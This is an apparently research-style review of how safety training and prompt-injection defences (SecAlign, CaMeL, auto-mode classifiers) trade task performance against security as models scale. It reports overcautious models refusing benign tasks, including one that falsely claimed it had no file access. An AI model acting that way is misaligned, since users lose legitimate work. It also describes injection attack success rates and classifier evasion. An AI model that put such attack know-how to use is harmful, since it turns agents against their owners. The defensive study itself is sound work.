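Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) first measured the tax with a prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they tested seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, placing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each task. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a language test, with no clear effect of model size. Training the models to behave as if the prompt were there also lowered Lambada scores slightly.

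Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained models of the same seven sizes more thoroughly. Paid workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies. In other conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained a "preference model" to predict these choices and used its scores as the reward for training the assistant.

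Bai and colleagues then averaged the assistants' scores on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard versions of ARC, and TriviaQA. The small models scored lower than before the training. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher when they saw only the question, and about the same when the prompt included worked examples. TriviaQA was the only test where the large models did not improve. The small models also got worse at programming, while the large ones improved modestly.

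Half the aim of the training was to make the models helpful, so this was not a test of safety training alone. The large models may have gained mainly by learning to follow instructions. The gain disappeared when worked examples showed them what to do, which fits that explanation.

The training data may also have favoured the large models. Nearly all the replies that workers rated came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from ratings of text unlike their own. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility. They also found the small models harder to train stably.

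Few later studies have repeated the comparison. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, an October 2026 review by Canale, cites only the two Anthropic studies as evidence that the alignment tax falls with size. It also mentions a counterexample, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which lost performance on some language tests until its developers mixed ordinary text back into the training. Bai and colleagues describe that model as larger than their own 52-billion-parameter one.

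Canale's own experiment measured how much training computation it took to correct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The amount hardly changed with model size for false answers, but it grew roughly with the square root of size for risky attitudes. These results don't show how much ability the models lost.

Training a model as an assistant can make its stories more predictable, which is a different kind of loss from failing a task, and this loss does shrink with size. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared models from three families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, before and after this training. The training moved the models further from professional writers on a measure of how predictable a text is, and it moved the larger models less.

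### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three of them on two sets of 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, pairs every harmful question with the same short thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long, varied reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that each model answered harmfully.

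| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made the models much safer but much less accurate. It lowered s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary Qwen model that s1.1-32B was built from scored 40.8%, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's average to 56.3%.

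Safety training sometimes lowered a model's accuracy without making it safer. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B scored eight points lower on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often. DeepSeek-32B lost only one point, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the data suited it because SafeChain's reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek model.

All three models have 32 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show an effect of size. Ability didn't predict the loss either, since the strongest model lost the most points with DirectRefusal and the weakest lost the most with SafeChain.

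Later methods try to protect the model's reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that, during safety training, freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can verify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports good results from merging models but finds that a slight loss usually remains. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, adding synthetic texts to the model's original training data, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability.

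### Training against prompt injection

Safety training can reduce more than an agent's accuracy on test questions. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), Li and Zhao used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks to compare undefended models with versions trained against prompt injection. They tested three training methods. StruQ trains a model to separate marked instructions from data. SecAlign trains it to prefer answering the user's request over answering a planted one, and Meta SecAlign is a later version of SecAlign. The tasks contained no real attacks, but Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results.

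| Model | Training | Valid first action | Tasks completed, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 84 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 78 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 83 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 49 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1 |

Many failures came at the first step, before the agent had read any tool result. StruQ models mostly wrote tool calls that the harness couldn't use. SecAlign models often refused. When the user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder, one SecAlign model replied that it had no access to files, although the prompt listed the tools for reading them. The harness then retried until the agent reached its ten-step limit.

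Mistral-7B, the weaker of the two undefended models, lost far more than Llama-3-8B. This matches the early results, but two models of nearly the same size can't establish a trend.

The completion figures also look too high. Li and Zhao say that a completed task needs a correct result, yet completed and timed-out tasks add up to 100% in every row, so no task is counted as finished with a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues measured only 20.6% benign utility for the newer Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark. So "completed" probably means that the agent finished, whether or not its answer was right. A bad first step was often recoverable, since Llama-3-8B with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but completed 80%.

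Li and Zhao also report that defended models often resist attacks less well than undefended ones. But they chose 160 of the 289 attacks in that test because undefended models refused them and defended models did not, so the choice of attacks partly accounts for the result.

### How one training recipe went wrong

Sizhe Chen, who led the development of SecAlign, has since found a similar failure in a much larger model and traced its causes. In *Meta-SecAlign*, a project of Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original SecAlign recipe to Llama-3.3-70B. The model's benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

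One cause was that the training examples nearly always put the planted instructions at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is usually the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, a model with this flaw returned an empty message.

The other cause was the example answers, which came from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. Chen and colleagues varied the position of the planted instructions and had Llama write its own example answers before training. The table shows the two changes separately.

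| Planted instructions | Author of the example answers | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| At the end | Llama-3.3-70B itself | 15.5% | 0% |
| At the start or end | text-davinci-003 | 15.5% | 0% |
| At the start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| At the start or end | Llama-3.3-70B itself | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Either flaw alone disabled the agent on most tasks. The gain of almost 25 points in the last row is specific to this model. The undefended version often produced no usable tool call or repeated itself. The training happened to fix both problems, but Chen and colleagues could not identify why.

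On other models, the improved recipe lowered scores by one or two tasks out of 97. Qwen3-4B fell from 43.3% to 42.3%, Qwen3.6-27B from 89.7% to 87.6%, and the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout from 56.7% to 54.6%. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, did not lose more than the others.

The small loss in performance comes with limited protection. *SecPO* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign against three attacks that adapt to the defence, and the most effective one succeeded 94.0% of the time. The paper's own training method reduced the highest success rate to 13.3%. According to *SecPO*, one weakness of Meta-SecAlign is that its training objective keeps the model close to the undefended version.

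### Why training and outside constraints might differ

The usual explanation for small models' losses is that a model with fewer parameters has less room to learn new behaviour without overwriting old skills. Bai and colleagues expected this to explain part of their result, since earlier research had found that larger models forget less during further training. Their preference models provide some direct evidence. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. But these models only rate replies, so the test doesn't show how much an assistant of the same size would forget.

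Another possible cause is that models learn to refuse too broadly. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is enough to avoid harm, and Bai and colleagues think models learn to give such replies more easily than they learn to be helpful. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Small models might be worse at telling dangerous requests apart from harmless ones that resemble them, but strong models can confuse them too. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, although a filter outside the model could have caused some of those refusals.

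The explanation with the best experimental support is the match between the model and its training data, which can favour either larger or smaller models. The original SecAlign recipe lowered Llama-3.3-70B's scores more than Llama-3.1-8B's on five of six general tests, and by the same amount on the sixth. On AlpacaEval2, which tests instruction following, the larger model lost 5.5 points and the smaller one lost 0.5. Imitating an outdated model's answers may do more harm to a model that can write better ones. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the data came from the largest models, and the small models' performance fell. Chen and colleagues directly tested the effect of where the answers came from, but only on one model.

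An outside constraint can reduce strong models' performance more than weak models' because it blocks good actions that weak models would rarely have carried out successfully, as the tool filter did in the *AgentDyn* experiments. Training could have the same effect if a model learned never to act on anything in an e-mail, even when its owner asked it to. Chen and colleagues tested a related ability by asking models to paraphrase sentences containing commands. Their trained 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 78.9% of the time and the undefended one 19.8%. The training had therefore not made the model ignore such text, but the test didn't cover tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow the commands.

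The closest comparison between training and outside constraints comes from two separate studies of what appears to be the same small model. Training with Meta-SecAlign lowered Qwen3-4B-2507's benign utility on AgentDojo by one point. The five outside defences that Xu and colleagues tested lowered it by between 15.5 and 44.4 points. The undefended model scored 61.9% in their harness but 43.3% in the Meta-SecAlign study, so neither the losses nor the protection are exactly comparable.

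## How does the cost of a constraint change as models improve?

Whether a constraint holds back stronger models more than weaker ones depends on what we measure. CaMeL, for example, usually lowers stronger models' scores by more percentage points, but some of them keep a larger share of their scores than weaker models do, and larger models often need fewer tokens to run it. Better models should eventually manage any extra work that a constraint creates, but they can't make up for an action it forbids, so the loss from forbidden actions should grow with ability.

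### Points, shares and tokens

Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL on 15 open models, including four sizes of Qwen3, three sizes of Gemma 4 and the stronger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table gives their benign utility on AgentDojo and average tokens per run.

| Model | Benign utility, without → with CaMeL | Points lost | Share retained | Tokens, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% → 10.3% | 7.2 | 59% | 20,300 → 125,200 |
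| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% → 19.6% | 13.4 | 59% | 48,000 → 86,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% → 23.7% | 23.7 | 50% | 53,800 → 84,900 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% → 29.9% | 36.1 | 45% | 26,300 → 64,600 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1% → 18.6% | 19.5 | 49% | 10,200 → 101,200 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5% → 33.0% | 16.5 | 67% | 14,000 → 86,400 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4% → 53.6% | 27.8 | 66% | 19,400 → 36,100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.7% → 42.3% | 48.4 | 47% | 28,400 → 52,800 |

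Between the weakest and the strongest model, the loss rises from 7 points to 48, while the share of the score retained falls only from 59% to 47%. Much of the difference in points arises because the stronger model starts with a higher score. A constraint that halved every score would take 10 points from a model at 20% and 45 points from a model at 90%.

The results also differ between the two families. Larger Qwen3 models lost more points and kept a smaller share of their scores. The largest Gemma 4 model lost the most points in its family but kept 66% of its score, compared with 49% for the smallest. The shares for weak models are unreliable because they are based on few tasks. Qwen3-1.7B's 59%, for example, is 10 tasks out of 17.

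Points are more useful for deciding whether to use a constraint, since each point lost represents tasks that the agent no longer completes. Shares are better for comparing how well different models maintain their performance under the constraint. A third method is to find the older model that performs as well without the constraint. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with CaMeL scored about the same on AssetOpsBench as the older GPT-4.1 did without it, and about five points lower on MultiAgentDojo. The constraint therefore cancelled roughly the progress that OpenAI had made on these benchmarks since GPT-4.1.

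The trend in token use is more favourable. In both families, CaMeL used fewer tokens on larger models, probably because their programs needed fewer repairs. Qwen3-1.7B used six times as many tokens with CaMeL as without it, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used less than twice as many. Larger models usually cost more per token, so the saving in money is smaller.

### Three forecasts

The three effects of a constraint change in different ways as models improve. Suppose a model completes a share u of its tasks without the constraint. The constraint prevents a share r of its failures, makes a share q of the tasks impossible, and demands extra work that the model gets right with probability w. If these effects are independent, the model's score with the constraint is:

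(1 − q) × w × [u + r(1 − u)]

The table shows what each effect would do alone, in percentage points. The numbers are invented, with r at 30% and q at 10%.

| Score without constraint | Success at the extra work | Errors removed | Options removed | Work added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | +24 | −2 | −10 |
| 50% | 70% | +15 | −5 | −15 |
| 80% | 90% | +6 | −8 | −8 |
| 95% | 98% | +1.5 | −9.5 | −1.9 |
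| 100% | 100% | 0 | −10 | 0 |

A constraint that only removes errors raises the score by r(1 − u), which shrinks to zero as the model stops making errors. A constraint that only removes good options lowers the score by q × u, which grows as the model improves. A constraint that only adds work lowers the score by u(1 − w), which rises at first and then falls to zero, as in the noisy-chooser example. A perfect model would lose exactly q, the share of tasks that the constraint makes impossible.

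That share depends on the tasks, and people tend to give better models harder jobs. Unlike most AgentDojo tasks, every *AgentDyn* task requires the agent to change its plan along the way. AgentDyn tasks also take twice as many steps on average (7.1 against 3.5). Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on these tasks, and it completed none with any of the four models they report in detail. Each model therefore lost its whole undefended score, which was 10 points for Llama 3.3 70B and between 52 and 60 for the other three. A benchmark of easily planned tasks understates this loss, especially for strong models, which could have completed many more of the harder tasks without CaMeL.

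DRIFT, a looser design that lets a model approve departures from the plan, reduced task completion less. With it, GPT-4o still completed 30% of AgentDyn's tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%. Llama solved seven tasks, up from six. This matches the pattern Foerster and colleagues reported, although one extra task isn't evidence that DRIFT helped Llama.

The next table sorts the four structures by the effect that seems to dominate.

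| Structure | Dominant effect | Forecast as models improve | What would reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Work added for weak planners, options removed for strong ones | Cost falls, then levels off at the tasks nobody can plan in advance | Showing the planner the data it can trust |
| Constrained decoding of the final answer | Errors removed | Gain fades, with little cost | Letting the model reason and call tools before the mask applies |
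| Tool restriction chosen in advance | Options removed | Cost grows | Keeping read-only tools, and asking the owner before restoring others |
| Typed outputs | Options removed when the task needs free text | Cost grows on those tasks | Types that carry more detail, at some risk to security |

Small changes in design can move a structure to another row. A mask that also covers the reasoning adds work, so it should hurt more capable models less, as it did among the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3 models on Last Letter. A filter that blocks only illegal chess moves removes nothing useful, so its benefit should fade as models improve. The forecast for typed outputs is the least certain, because Jacob and colleagues tested only one model on each task.

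The forecast for plan-then-execute is based on models that are already out of date. Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on the benchmark's standard attack. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, are weaker than those in use in December 2026. The newest models may already write CaMeL's programs with little trouble, but a program fixed in advance would still fail on tasks like AgentDyn's.

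### Are stronger models easier to attack?

The benefit of a security constraint also changes, because it depends on how often attacks would succeed without the constraint. Xu and colleagues found that, in both model families, attacks on undefended models succeeded more often when the model was larger. CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks, so we can divide the loss in utility by the reduction in attack success.

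| Model | Attack success, undefended | Points of utility lost per point of attack success prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.9% | 1.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.6% | 30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.1% | 2.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 38.4% | 0.7 |

In the Qwen3 family, CaMeL's benefit grew almost as fast as its cost. In the Gemma 4 family, the benefit grew much faster than the cost, so the trade-off was far better for the largest model than for the smallest.

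These ratios assume that every run contains an attack. If only one run in 1,000 contained one, the owner of an agent based on Qwen3-32B would give up about 1,200 completed tasks for each attack prevented. That may be worthwhile if an attack could empty a bank account, but not if the agent only sorts newsletters.

Other evidence contradicts a simple link between size and vulnerability. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models with 210 attacks, chosen from more than 194,000 that people had written in an online game. Each test reconstructs one moment in an agent's work, inserts an attack, and scores the model's next response. With reasoning off, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Turning reasoning on made most models safer, but not the smallest ones, such as GPT-5 nano. More capable models were generally more secure, although the two most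 capable ranked 8th and 14th for security.

Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. On AgentDojo, a weak model can look safe because it fails at the attacker's task, which may take several correct tool calls. Bazinska and colleagues score a single response, so a model's incompetence protects it less. They also found that larger size helped modestly when reasoning was on, whereas Xu and colleagues had switched it off. Many of the 34 models are also commercial products whose providers add their own safeguards.

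If this explanation is right, models become better at carrying out any instruction as they improve, including an attacker's. Their developers may also train them to ignore instructions in untrusted data, but that doesn't follow from greater ability, so the net effect should vary from one model family to another.

Studies differ on whether larger models are easier to attack. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models that could all do the ordinary task well. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 42.5% on the 14-billion one, but only 27.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), where models ranked search results, larger Gemma 3 models were mostly easier to fool, but the pattern among Qwen3 models was irregular. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), instructions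 hidden in web pages worked less often on large models (1.2%) than on small ones (4.2%).

Frontier models show no consistent trend either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the contest in which human attackers broke all 13 models. The correlation between a model's score on science questions and its vulnerability was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate was lower for more capable models, falling from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on the first and 4.8% on the second. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. In *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-5 was more vulnerable than both the newer GPT-5.4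 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

Known attacks now rarely work against some frontier models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, so attackers who targeted the new ones might do better, as CAISI's testers did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, a developer who sees a rate of 0.09% has little apparent reason to give up several points of utility for a stricter defence.

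### Who would choose the constraint?

The makers of a small agent may want some constraints even if nobody attacks it. A mask on the final answer prevents malformed output, and a checker can stop an agent from losing games through illegal moves. CapLite uses fewer tokens than an undefended agent, which matters on a phone, although it roughly halves the average score. CaMeL, however, lowered the small models' scores and multiplied their token use, so security would be the only reason to use it.

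Frontier developers have less to gain from the errors a constraint prevents and more to lose from the options it removes. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the resulting trade-off. It presents CaMeL as a design with firm security guarantees and recommends fixed limits on what agents can reach. But it also warns that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers, models that flag suspicious inputs or actions.

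Users of coding agents often remove constraints that interrupt them. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command or file change. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this stops people from starting a large task and walking away. It reports that users approved 97% of the requests, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

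But people don't object to all oversight. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans come up less often than actions and give people something substantial to judge.

Asking people for frequent approvals also provides less security than it seems to. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, in one approval request per session, replaced the command with an obviously dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

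Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. A classifier examines each action, lets routine ones through, and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three in a row, the software goes back to asking the user. Among business customers, users of auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. They may have been more productive to begin with, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

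The classifier also missed 7% of the attacks designed to defeat it in tests, even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic chose a check that is less certain than CaMeL's but interferes less with the agent's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar reason why some users avoid sandboxes, which are safer because they isolate the agent so it can do little damage. Each new capability has to be configured in the sandbox, so a more versatile agent requires more maintenance.

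### Constraints that save human attention

Constraints may not hold models back more as the models improve, because the constraints can improve too. Better planners may write programs that cover more situations, although the results on OSWorld were mixed. Developers can also apply strict rules only where mistakes would be serious. An agent that pays the plumber needs a check on the transfer, but it can search the inbox freely as long as nothing it reads can trigger a payment or leave the system.

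Software developers also differ in how much autonomy they give coding agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 53% of those surveyed gave agents high autonomy for testing, but only 39% did so for security and compliance work. Preferences varied more between developers than between activities, so a single fixed policy would be too strict for some developers and too loose for others.

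The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. This is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

A stronger argument is that a constraint can let an agent do more without supervision. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons required the defended agent to finish without human help but let the undefended agent take any action. In practice, a cautious company would make the undefended agent ask for approval before every consequential action.

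They therefore propose two measures of autonomy. The first is the number of human approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals, so k = 0 means it needed no approvals. They tested four agents based on o3-mini on AgentDojo. In the table, "labels" are tags that track which data is trustworthy and who may see it. The software asks for approval only when an action's labels break a rule.

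| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels added | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides, which also hides untrusted data from the planner | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, which also tells the planner the rules | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, the constrained agents do much better. Adding labels cut the number of approvals by a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues' own design, Prudentia, cut approvals further because the model could take the rules into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a trusted colleague e-mails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the list once instead of approving ten separate actions.

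The value of this advantage depends on what people would do without the constraint. A bank that reviews every transfer would save time by needing fewer approvals. A programmer who has already switched off the checks would save none and might complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person would recognise and stop any action caused by an attack. The testers let most dangerous commands through, which casts doubt on that assumption and strengthens the case for letting code decide.

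More capable agents take on longer jobs with more consequential actions, so the number of approvals saved could grow. The experiments don't yet establish this. Fides needed 36.8 approvals with the newer o4-mini, almost twice as many as with o3-mini, while Prudentia needed 19.2. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, Prudentia needed no approvals, but the user only asked it to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither job requires the agent to decide what to do based on a stranger's text.
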